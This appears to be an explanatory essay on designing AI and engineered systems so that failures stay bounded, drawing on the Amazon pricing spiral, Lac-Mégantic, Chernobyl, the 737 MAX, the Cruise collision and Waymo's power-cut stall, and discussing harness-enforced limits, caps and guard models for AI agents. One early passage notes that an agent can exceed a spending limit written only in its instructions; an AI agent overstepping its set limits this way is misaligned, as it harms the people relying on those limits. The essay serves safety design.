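# Designing AI Failures to Be Bounded Rather Than Runaway

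## What makes a failure bounded or runaway?

A bounded failure can cause only a limited amount of harm, even if nobody intervenes. In a runaway failure, the harm keeps growing until something outside the failure intervenes. Engineers have long designed machinery with this difference in mind, and stock exchanges and software developers make similar distinctions. The difference now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because AI systems carry out long series of actions, such as editing files or spending money, without anyone approving each one.

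Two booksellers' pricing programs produced what looks like a runaway failure on Amazon's marketplace in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), written that April by the biologist Eisen, describes how the programs pushed an out-of-print textbook to the price in the title. Once a day, the program of a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of another seller, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27%. At that pace, a copy that starts at $134.97, the price to which bordeebook later returned, passes $23 million in about 51 days. Neither program checked whether its output was sensible. The climb ended when somebody noticed, and UPI (2011) reported Eisen's guess that an Amazon employee had corrected the prices by hand.

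That November, a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, *some restrictions apply* (2011), described two used copies of an art book listed at $999.99 and $999.98, when new copies cost about $60. One commenter guessed that two pricing programs had kept raising their prices in response to each other until one reached a built-in cap. Another thought $999.99 was a default setting, and nobody in the discussion knew for certain. A $999.99 cap in bordeebook's program would have stopped the textbook's climb from $134.97 on the ninth day, at an unreasonable price that did no further harm.

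The textbook's price rose through positive feedback, a loop in which an effect strengthens its own cause. A failure can also run away without feedback. A program that keeps losing $100 a minute has no limit on its losses, though they take longer to become ruinous.

To end a failure, a system has to reach a safe state, a condition it can enter and stay in without causing further harm. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, requires only an operating mode "without an unreasonable level of risk", as quoted in CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025). An oil and gas industry standard, excerpted in the drilling glossary IADC Lexicon, warns that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the process, and that a state that is safe for one function can raise the danger for another. A safe state may also leave part of the system working. Electropedia's *safe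 fall-back state* (2017) gives the international electrical vocabulary's term for a safe state with reduced functionality.

Graceful degradation means losing performance gradually as conditions worsen, instead of collapsing. TechTarget's *graceful degradation* describes its purpose as preventing catastrophic failure, but degrading gracefully does not guarantee that a failure is bounded. A program that runs at a tenth of its normal speed while corrupting records has degraded gracefully, yet there is no limit to the damage it can do. If it crashed at the first bad record instead, it would have collapsed, but the crash would prevent further damage.

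An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools or machinery to pursue a task. Most current agents are built on a large language model, which by itself only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls and can refuse them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) places permissions, timeouts and loop limits in the harness, and distinguishes these controls from written instructions to the model, which influence its behavior without enforcing anything. An agent can therefore exceed a spending limit written in its instructions, but the harness can enforce that limit if the agent has no way to edit it.

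### Probability and severity

A design can reduce how often a system fails without reducing how much harm each failure does, or the reverse. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. An analyst can use this list to draw a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Making failures rarer lowers the curve, while bounding them brings it to zero beyond a chosen level of damage.

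Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Suppose one agent loses $10 in every hundredth task and another loses $1 million in every ten-millionth. Both lose an average of ten cents per task, but the second fails 100,000 times less often. A firm that compared only failure rates would therefore choose the second agent, even if the firm could not survive a $1 million loss.

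In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to AI agents. They score an agent's safety as one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. They credit the formula to Kaplan and Garrick, who had called it misleading. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets 0.99, the same score as an agent that commits a low-severity one in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, arguing that an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic in the other 1% should not score well.

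Testing can also miss rare failures. One customer-service benchmark has 26 verified tasks, and running each five times gives 130 trials. A failure that occurs once in a thousand trials would not appear in 88% of test campaigns of that size. A low or zero failure rate in testing therefore puts no upper limit on the harm from a failure that has not yet occurred.

One response is to make failure so unlikely that its severity stops mattering. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviews the old dispute over whether that can work. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory (1984) holds that accidents are inevitable in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part passes quickly to the next. Other researchers point to organizations that have run hazardous systems for decades without a major accident. They add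 that an inevitable accident hardly matters if the expected wait is longer than the system's working life. That reply is fair for a single plant with a trained crew but much weaker for software, because running thousands of copies at once can shorten a very long expected wait to a few weeks.

Limits on severity also cover causes that nobody has foreseen. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category to every list of scenarios for those the analysts had not thought of, and estimating its probability. A limit on total loss applies to that category without that estimate, since it works the same way whatever the cause.

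### The arithmetic of feedback

Suppose an initial error does harm x, and each round of error causes k times as much harm in the next. The total is x + kx + k²x and so on. Call the sum S. Multiplying S by k gives the same series without its first term, so kS = S − x, and therefore S = x/(1−k). This holds only for k below 1. At k = 1 every round adds another x, and above 1 every round adds more than the last, so the total has no limit. For an initial error that costs $100:

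| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 0.9 | $651 | $995 | $1,000 |
| 1.0 | $1,000 | $5,000 | none |
| 1.1 | $1,594 | $116,391 | none |

Bounded and runaway failures are hard to tell apart early on. After five rounds, the total is about $410 at k = 0.9 and $611 at k = 1.1. The ceiling also becomes more sensitive to small changes in k as k approaches 1. It is ten times the original error at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. If an engineer measures k as 0.95, give or take 0.05, the ceiling could be as low as ten times the original error, or there could be no ceiling.

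The formula assumes that k stays constant, but in real systems it often does not. Researchers on large computer systems study metastable failures, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes as temporary failures whose effects persist after the original fault has gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple case in which a server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client's software resends any request that has waited four steps for an answer. After a modest surge in demand, the server cleared its backlog and returned to normal. After an unsafe surge, the backlog grew without limit, even though demand had fallen back to 30.

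A rough calculation explains the difference. Once more than 140 requests are waiting, a new request waits longer than four steps, and the client's software sends at least one duplicate of it. The 30 requests arriving each step then become 60 or more, but the system can handle only 35. The queue grows, and the longer waits lead to more duplicates of each request. In effect, k is below 1 while the queue is short and above 1 once it passes a certain length, so the system would appear bounded in a test that applies only small shocks.

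### The arithmetic of stopping

Stop time is the time from the start of a failure to the end of the harmful activity. It includes the time people or monitoring software take to detect the problem, the time to work out what is wrong, and the time for the stop to take effect.

A failure that loses a steady $100 a minute and takes 45 minutes to stop costs $4,500. If the rate instead starts at $100 a minute and doubles every five minutes, it reaches $51,200 a minute by the time the failure is stopped. Assuming smooth growth, the total loss is about $369,000, and half of that falls in the last five minutes.

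A faster stop therefore saves far more when a failure is growing than when it is steady. Halving the stop time to 22.5 minutes halves the steady loss to $2,250, but it cuts the growing loss by 96%, to about $15,600. For the same reason, a slightly late response adds far more to a growing loss than to a steady one.

A hard cap is a limit on a total, such as money spent or steps taken, that blocks further action once reached. A $1,000 cap limits both losses to $1,000, stopping the steady one after ten minutes and the growing one after a little more than six. Whoever sets the cap does not need to know which sort of failure will occur or how quickly anyone will respond. The cap holds only if the software checks each expense before it goes through. It also limits only what the software counts, so a spending cap does not stop an AI from deleting a database.

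### Four places to act

To combine these calculations, let s be the number of rounds per minute and T the stop time in minutes, so that a failure runs for s × T rounds. For any k other than 1, the total harm is x(k^(sT) − 1)/(k − 1), capped at C, the most there is to lose. A designer who takes the initial error as given can still change the strength of the feedback (k), the speed of action (s), the stop time (T) and the total at stake (C).

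In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, identified three of the four factors while studying weapons that select their own targets. Scharre defined a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before a human operator could correct it. That harm depends on the speed of engagements, the delay before corrective action and the amount of ammunition on board, along with the weapon's inherent hazard and geographic reach. Scharre did not list the fourth factor, feedback between one error and the next.

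Later sections test each of the four against evidence from machines, markets, software and AI agents. Some of the four offer stronger guarantees than others. Holding k below 1 is enough on its own to bound a failure, and so is limiting the total at stake.

A rate limit, which caps the number of actions per unit of time, only slows the harm. Slowing it can still be very valuable when errors feed on each other. With k at 1.1 and an initial error of $100, one round a minute for 45 minutes costs about $71,900, while one round every five minutes over the same 45 minutes costs about $1,360. Both losses keep growing without a stop.

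Stopping a failure quickly caps the total harm only if the stop is automatic and the rate of harm is also limited. If a person has to stop it, the failure is still runaway, even if someone has caught it in time so far. Scharre gives the example of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic. The car has a steering wheel, but an inattentive passenger cannot take over fast enough for it to help. Scharre calls this "merely the illusion of control".

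A ceiling can also be too high to be much use. In the worst case that Scharre considers, an autonomous weapon keeps attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. That failure still counts as bounded under the definition above. Identical copies raise the ceiling further, because a software flaw in one weapon is probably present in every other weapon of its type. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several supposedly independent protections or units at once. If 500 agents share a flaw and each has its own $1,000 cap, the ceiling on the loss is $500,000.

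## How do engineers make machines fail safe?

Engineers call a machine fail-safe if a fault moves it to a safe state. The usual example is the air brake that George Westinghouse developed for trains in the nineteenth century. In earlier air brakes, the driver sent compressed air down a pipe to press the brake shoes against the wheels, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. Westinghouse reversed the arrangement and used air pressure to hold the brakes off.

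The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014) describes how the modern version works. A compressor on the locomotive keeps a pipe along the whole train at about 90 pounds per square inch (psi), and every car carries its own reservoir of compressed air. A stop then happens in four steps:

1. The driver lets air out of the pipe, or the train breaks in two and the air escapes.
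2. The pressure in the pipe falls below the pressure in each car's reservoir.
3. The difference moves a valve on the car, which connects the reservoir to the brake cylinder.
4. Air from the reservoir pushes the brake shoes against the wheels, and they stay there until the locomotive restores the pressure in the pipe.

Every car already holds the energy for the stop when the fault occurs, and nobody has to notice the break or send a command.

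The design handles a sudden loss of pressure much better than a gradual one. A slow leak does not trigger an emergency stop, and the Board warns that the pipe may fail to trigger one once its pressure is below 40 psi. A driver who brakes repeatedly on a long descent can also use up the reservoirs' air faster than the compressor replaces it.

A slow air leak contributed to the disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. An engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope overnight, then released the automatic brakes. Seven hand brakes and the locomotives' separate air brakes held the train. Those locomotive brakes work in the old way and release when the pressure drops. The engineer left them on while testing the hand brakes, so the test could not show whether the hand brakes would hold the train alone. The railway's rules required at least nine hand brakes for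 a train of that length and barred crews from relying on air brakes for parking.

That night the lead locomotive caught fire. Firefighters put out the fire by cutting off the locomotive's fuel, which also stopped the compressor. The train needed air pressure in its brakes to stay parked, so when enough air had leaked away, at about 1 a.m., it began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour before it derailed in the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

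The siding beside the oil train had a derail, a mechanical device on the rail that throws runaway cars off the track. It protected the main track from cars rolling out of the siding, but the train was parked on the main track, with no derail ahead of it. A derail there would probably have ended the runaway at low speed in a rural area, regardless of the condition of the brakes.

### Protection by physics and protection by a device

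Somebody has to install and maintain brakes and derails, but in a nuclear reactor some of the protection can come from the physics of the core. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. Nuclear engineers use k for the ratio of fissions in one generation to fissions in the generation before. The arithmetic is the same as for compounding errors, with power steady at k = 1 and growing when k is higher. Reactivity measures how far k is from 1.

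In most reactors, a rise in power heats the uranium fuel, which then absorbs more neutrons without splitting. This lowers the reactivity, and the rise levels off. *Appendix A to Part 50—General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, a US regulation, requires that the immediate feedback in a core operating at power tend to counteract a rapid increase in reactivity.

Researchers in Japan tested such protection on the HTTR, an experimental gas-cooled reactor. In three tests at up to 30 megawatts, they stopped all the coolant circulators and disabled the systems that control reactivity. According to the OECD NEA's *Loss of forced coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027*, the chain reaction restarted each time before passive features stabilized the reactor.

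Negative feedback limits the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel afterward, so the reactor also needs a way to remove that heat. GRS, a German nuclear safety organization, reports that China's HTR-PM reactor cooled itself without active intervention when its normal system for removing this heat was unavailable. GRS still objects to calling the whole reactor "inherently safe" and applies the phrase only to particular characteristics.

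The RBMK reactors at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, could have positive feedback instead. They relied mainly on graphite to slow neutrons to the speeds that sustain fission, while their cooling water absorbed neutrons. When some of the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, k rose, and the extra power boiled more water. The void coefficient measures this effect of steam on reactivity.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the void coefficient varied with the state of the core. It was negative with fresh fuel and became positive as the fuel burned and operators removed the extra absorbers needed for the first load. In normal operation, other effects outweighed the positive coefficient, so a quick rise in power still reduced reactivity. On the night of the accident in April 1986, those effects no longer outweighed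 it. The reactor resembled the overloaded server in the previous section, which recovered from small surges in demand but not from a large one.

An emergency shutdown system is supposed to stop such a surge by pushing neutron-absorbing rods into the core. It has to detect the problem, work when needed and act faster than the power rises. Chernobyl's rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. Each also had a length of graphite below the absorber, and when a fully withdrawn rod started to move in, the graphite displaced water at the bottom of the core and raised the reactivity there. The operators triggered the shutdown just before the surge that destroyed the reactor, and the IAEA group concluded that the shutdown "may well have been the decisive contributory factor". Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had found the flaw in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants about it and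 promised design changes, but never made them.

The structure around the core also had a limit, which was the steam from two ruptured fuel channels. If more ruptured at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and sever all the remaining channels, so slightly more initial damage would cause a far larger accident.

Negative feedback responds to every change in power, while a shutdown system can sit idle for years with an undetected fault. Suppose a device develops a hidden fault once in 100 years, on average. If engineers test it every year, a fault lasts about six months before they find it, so the device is out of order about 0.5% of the time. If they test it every ten years, it is out of order about 5% of the time. Operators can also disable a shutdown system. At Chernobyl, they could bypass automatic shutdown signals with jumper wires, and the operating procedures allowed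 this in some circumstances.

Physics therefore gives the stronger protection where it is available, but only under the conditions engineers have checked. A reactor whose feedback is negative at full power may still need a device to keep it out of states where the feedback turns positive.

### Redundancy and common-cause failure

Engineers often install more than one protective device in case one fails. If two devices each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together only once in a million attempts, provided their failures are independent.

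At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, opening either of two circuit breakers would release the control rods into the core. On February 22, 1983, both breakers received an automatic signal to open, but neither did. The same thing happened three days later. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 75* attributes the failures of both breakers to the same cause, excessive wear from improper maintenance of the relays that opened them.

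Operators shut the reactor down by hand each time, the second time about 30 seconds after the automatic signal. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* explains that the manual control opened the same breakers through different relays. The worn relays were fail-safe in one respect, since they were supposed to open the breakers whenever they lost voltage, which protects a reactor from a power cut but not from a worn mechanism. The relays that worked needed power to open the breakers. The Commission then required many plants to connect the automatic signal to both types of relay.

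Engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes by assuming that a fixed fraction of each device's failures come from a cause that disables every device at once. If that fraction is 5%, two devices that each fail once in 1,000 attempts fail together about once in 20,000, or 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Adding a third identical device barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too.

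Under the US reactor criteria, several failures caused by one event count as a single failure, and no single failure may disable the protection system. The criteria also call for diversity, the use of devices that work on different principles, and require two independent systems for controlling reactivity. Diversity is harder to rely on in software. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience with critical systems such as flight controls. They have little doubt that a separately developed backup makes a system more reliable, but find it very hard to show how much more, because engineers cannot assume that the two programs will fail independently.

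### Failure targets

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets the required reliability of a protective function according to the harm it prevents. Engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would happen without protection and how serious it would be. They then decide how often they can tolerate it, and the ratio of the two frequencies gives the target. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection, and its owner can accept one overflow in 20,000 years. An automatic shutoff may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed.

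The standard sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that rarely has to act, the levels are:

| Level | Permitted chance of failure when the function has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

The tank's shutoff needs SIL 3. For functions that operate continuously, the standard instead limits dangerous failures per hour. Higher levels also require stricter software development methods, since a spare copy of a program has the same bugs.

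The target safety integrity level (SIL) for a protection system depends on how serious an accident would be, but it limits only the probability that the protection fails. If a SIL 4 shutoff on a storage tank fails, the tank spills as much as it would have without one. A wall around the tank that can hold its entire contents limits the size of the spill.

Testing alone also cannot confirm very low failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby give an aviation requirement of less than one critical failure in a billion hours. One aircraft would need to fly for about 114,000 years to reach that total, and even a large fleet could not reach it before entering service. Engineers rely instead on knowing in detail how the system works.

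### Limits on authority

Engineers can also limit an automatic system's authority, meaning how far it can move a machine. Boeing set such a limit for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on its 737 MAX airliner, then raised it. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted farther forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. MCAS pushed the nose back down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

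According to official investigations in Indonesia and the United States, Boeing first intended MCAS for high-speed maneuvers and allowed it to move the stabilizer about 0.6 degrees per activation. It acted only if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were both high. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther for the same effect. The final design allowed up to 2.5 degrees per activation and no longer required a high g-force. It took the angle of attack from a single sensor.

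Both limits applied to each activation separately, and there was no limit on the number of activations. MCAS reset when a pilot moved the stabilizer back with the electric trim switches, and it could act again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still showed a high angle. If a pilot took back 1.5 degrees after each movement of 2.5 degrees, the stabilizer would be four degrees out of place after four rounds, even though no activation had exceeded its limit.

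On October 29, 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a reading about 21 degrees too high. The plane's MCAS software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March after another false reading, killing 157. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction. Repeated activations are no more dangerous than a single one if pilots fully correct each of them.

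Bloomfield and Rushby regard the crashes as an extreme example of a typical problem. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by software departing from its specification. The errors they describe occur earlier, when engineers decide what could go wrong and what the system must do about it. In this case, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of one faulty sensor. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors and shuts off if they disagree. It acts only once for each episode of high angle of attack, which in effect limits its total action, whereas the original limited only each individual action. Pilots can also always overcome it with the control column.

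### A simple controller in reserve

Some machines perform best with a controller that is too complex for anyone to verify. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed pairing such a controller with a much simpler one that engineers can verify. In this design, called the Simplex architecture, the complex controller normally runs the machine, and switching software gives control to the simple one when danger is near.

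The switching condition depends on a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Before each command takes effect, the switching software calculates the worst state the command could lead to by the next check. If that state is inside the region, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. For some machines, engineers can define the region as the states where xᵀPx is below 1. Here x lists how far the machine is from its target state, and P is a table of weights. The simple controller always reduces xᵀPx, so a machine that starts inside the region stays there.

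A vehicle approaching a wall at 20 meters per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second, needs 40 meters to stop. The switching software checks the vehicle every tenth of a second, and between checks the complex controller could speed it up by 0.2 meters per second. In the worst case, the vehicle covers another 2 meters before the next check and then needs 40.8 meters to stop. The simple controller must therefore take over about 43 meters from the wall. This protects the vehicle however bad the complex controller is, as long as the brakes work as assumed.

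If engineers are unsure of the road surface, they may assume that the brakes are half as strong. The simple controller then takes over at about 84 meters, even on a dry road where it could have waited until 43 meters. In a crowded area, a vehicle might spend most of its time under simple control, so the complex controller would be of little use. Needless takeovers also give operators a reason to disable the protection.

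Runtime assurance refers to protections that check a system's behavior while it operates. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to systems that learn by trial and error. Its shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. The paper derives the shield from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings, so the shield can miss dangers that the model leaves out.

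Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) tested a version of Simplex with neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their test cases included a rover crossing a field of obstacles and an artificial pancreas, which controls a patient's insulin. In traditional Simplex, the simple controller stays in charge after it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control to the network once it is safe to do so, and retrain the network to make unsafe commands less common. This makes an early switch less of a drawback, but the safety guarantee still comes from the simple controller and the recovery region.

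### What these methods assume

Fail-safe design works best against hazards that engineers have identified. Westinghouse knew that hoses burst, and reactor designers can list the earthquakes and pipe breaks a reactor must survive. Bloomfield and Rushby describe traditional safety engineering as eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to documenting an argument that the whole system is safe. The early steps are difficult for a general-purpose AI model because its developer does not know where customers will use it. The later steps are difficult for any system based on machine learning because nobody understands in enough detail how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest working through representative applications in full and leaving the makers of each product to analyze its particular hazards.

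The methods also need a boundary that instruments can measure. Operators can tell whether a reactor core is within safe limits from a few readings of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of the core. Some limits on an AI agent are just as easy to measure, such as how much it has spent or which files it may open. Other boundaries depend on meaning, and no instrument can measure whether an email will mislead its reader or whether a change to a program will later expose private data.

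A developer could ask a second AI model to judge such cases, but that model would be as hard to verify as the first, and a simple guard is valuable because engineers can verify it. If both models learned from similar data, they may also make the same mistakes, which would be a common-cause failure. Bloomfield and Rushby found that the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024 did not mention guards or layered protection of this kind. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjustments to the model itself, which the two criticize as making the model its own guard.

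Finally, the machine must be able to reach a safe state. An agent that drafts documents can usually stop at any point without causing harm, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them unusable in both the old system and the new one. An aircraft in flight also cannot safely switch off its controls.

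## What if stopping is itself dangerous?

An airliner a few seconds from touchdown in fog has no safe way to stop. If its autopilot switched off, the pilots would have to land on a runway they could barely see. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it keeps working after a fault because stopping would be dangerous. Automatic landing is a standard example, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets detailed rules for it.

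EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) defines a fail-passive landing system as one that keeps the aircraft on its path after a fault but requires the pilot to take over. One typical design compares the outputs of two autopilots. If they disagree, there is no way to tell which is wrong, so neither can continue. A fail-operational system can finish the landing by itself after a fault. It may have three autopilots, so that if one fails, the other two can continue and check each other. The system is then only fail-passive, because a second fault would make the two remaining autopilots disagree.

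When an airliner lands in the worst visibility, the right response to a fault depends on the aircraft's height. Manufacturers set an alert height for these landings, which is at least 100 feet above the runway and normally no more than 300. If part of the backup equipment fails above the alert height, the pilots normally abandon the landing and climb away, a maneuver called a go-around. If it fails below that height, they continue the landing. An airliner typically descends about 12 feet per second on approach, so it covers the last 100 feet in about eight seconds. If faults arrive at a steady rate, a second one is 450 times less likely in eight seconds than in an hour. The system therefore has to keep working only until the aircraft is safely on the ground.

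EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), from the same rulebook, sets the limits on failure. A fail-passive system may lose automatic control in the final part of the descent at most once in 1,000 approaches. For a fail-operational system, total loss below the alert height must be "extremely remote", and designers must take special precautions against redundant parts disconnecting together. The automatic go-around must also keep working if the radio guidance from the ground shuts down, because losing that guidance is itself a reason to go around.

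### The minimal risk condition

A car can usually stop, but some places are much more dangerous to stop in than others. Standards for automated driving therefore use the term "minimal risk condition". SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering association's standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the surroundings, the car may stop in its lane, move out of traffic first or drive back to its depot. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car with a minor sensor fault, which might pull off a highway onto the hard shoulder, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, which might stop at once.

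A car needs some fail-operational ability to reach the roadside. In one of SAE's examples, the main electrical supply fails and the car uses a backup to reach its stopping place.

Despite the name, the risk in a minimal risk condition does not have to be minimal in any objective sense, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that such a condition is not a safe state if its risk is above the accepted threshold. The concept also assumes that less motion means less risk, an assumption that *When Stopping Fails* (2026) makes explicit.

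A stop can become more dangerous as traffic changes. *Automated vehicles* (2026) warns that even a car on the shoulder may have to move again quickly. A remote operator may then have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable place and ordering a maneuver with an unacceptable risk of harm.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco. It then drove on with her underneath. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first, as she crossed against the signal, and thrown her into the Cruise car's path. Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. That analysis and Koopman's reconstruction give the following sequence:

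| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The Cruise car stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a stop |
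| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop or pull over to the outermost lane so that the car did not block traffic. The choice depended partly on where the impact had occurred. The software had an inaccurate position for the pedestrian and wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, which led it to pull over. Exponent identified this as the root cause. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabeled lane edge in its map kept the software from treating its position as a valid stopping place.

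According to Koopman, Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the crash. Instead, the fallback relied on the same misinterpretation of the scene as the system it was meant to protect against, which is a common-cause failure. EASA's go-around rule excludes this kind of dependence.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles that November. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had ceased operations. Its closing report, *ODI Resume* (2025), quotes Cruise's description of the defect, which could make the car try to pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise said that with the update the car would have remained stationary.

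Koopman suggests that the original choice may have come from pressure to keep robotaxis from blocking streets, after several highly publicized incidents. Staying put has drawbacks, but after a collision they are usually small compared with the possible harm from moving. If dragging a trapped person is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, waiting a minute is better whenever the chance that someone is trapped exceeds one in 100,000. The chance is far higher when a car has just hit something that might be a person. Moving could be better on a fast road, where other vehicles might run into a stationary car.

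Koopman recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and not move until its software has located every pedestrian, including anyone under the car. In this case, five seconds would have been enough for staff to connect. Notes from Cruise's internal review record that one remote operator saw the pedestrian land on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", but by then the car was already pulling over.

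### Choosing among fallbacks

Cruise already graded its responses to equipment faults. A table in Cruise's filing lists five degraded states:

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base |
| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
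| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering away from high-risk areas such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brake quickly to a stop in the lane |

Grading prevents a minor sensor fault from stranding a car in traffic and reserves the crudest response for a car that can do nothing better. But the scale is based only on what the car can still do, not on what is around it. The Cruise car was working normally before the collision and was fully able to drive, but with a person underneath it, the right response was to stay still.

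A graded fallback also depends on an accurate diagnosis to select the right grade. When the diagnosis is doubtful, designers can have the system choose the response that does the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong. For a car that has just hit an unidentified object at low speed in a city, that usually means staying put and calling for help.

Independent sensing can catch some wrong diagnoses. A comparison of wheel speeds, which did not depend on recognizing a pedestrian, ended the dragging. Without it, Koopman writes, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. But the check triggered a stop only about four seconds after the car began to pull over, and the car took another three seconds to come to rest. It also worked only by luck, because it was meant to detect a loss of control over the car's movement, not a pedestrian.

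Extra sensors alone would not have been enough. One of the car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view the whole time, and the software even detected them briefly, but it never classified or tracked them. The fallback therefore needs a separate way of interpreting the evidence as well as separate sensors. This could be a person looking at the camera images, or a simple rule that blocks all movement after a collision until a sensor under the car shows the space is clear. If such a check can block movement but not order it, its errors leave the car standing still. However, stopped cars would block more lanes, and every unnecessary stop would add to the remote staff's work.

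### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

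Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Requests spiked, creating a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

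A single car can sensibly wait a few seconds for a second opinion at a dark intersection, but trouble came when many cars did so at once. Waymo's account does not include the number of requests or the waiting times, so the figures in this example are invented. If 800 cars each need a confirmation about every four minutes while moving, and a remote team can answer 100 requests a minute, then 200 requests arrive each minute at first and a queue forms. Cars in the queue send no new requests, so it stops growing when 400 cars are waiting and the 400 still moving send 100 requests a minute. Each waiting car stands at its intersection for about four minutes.

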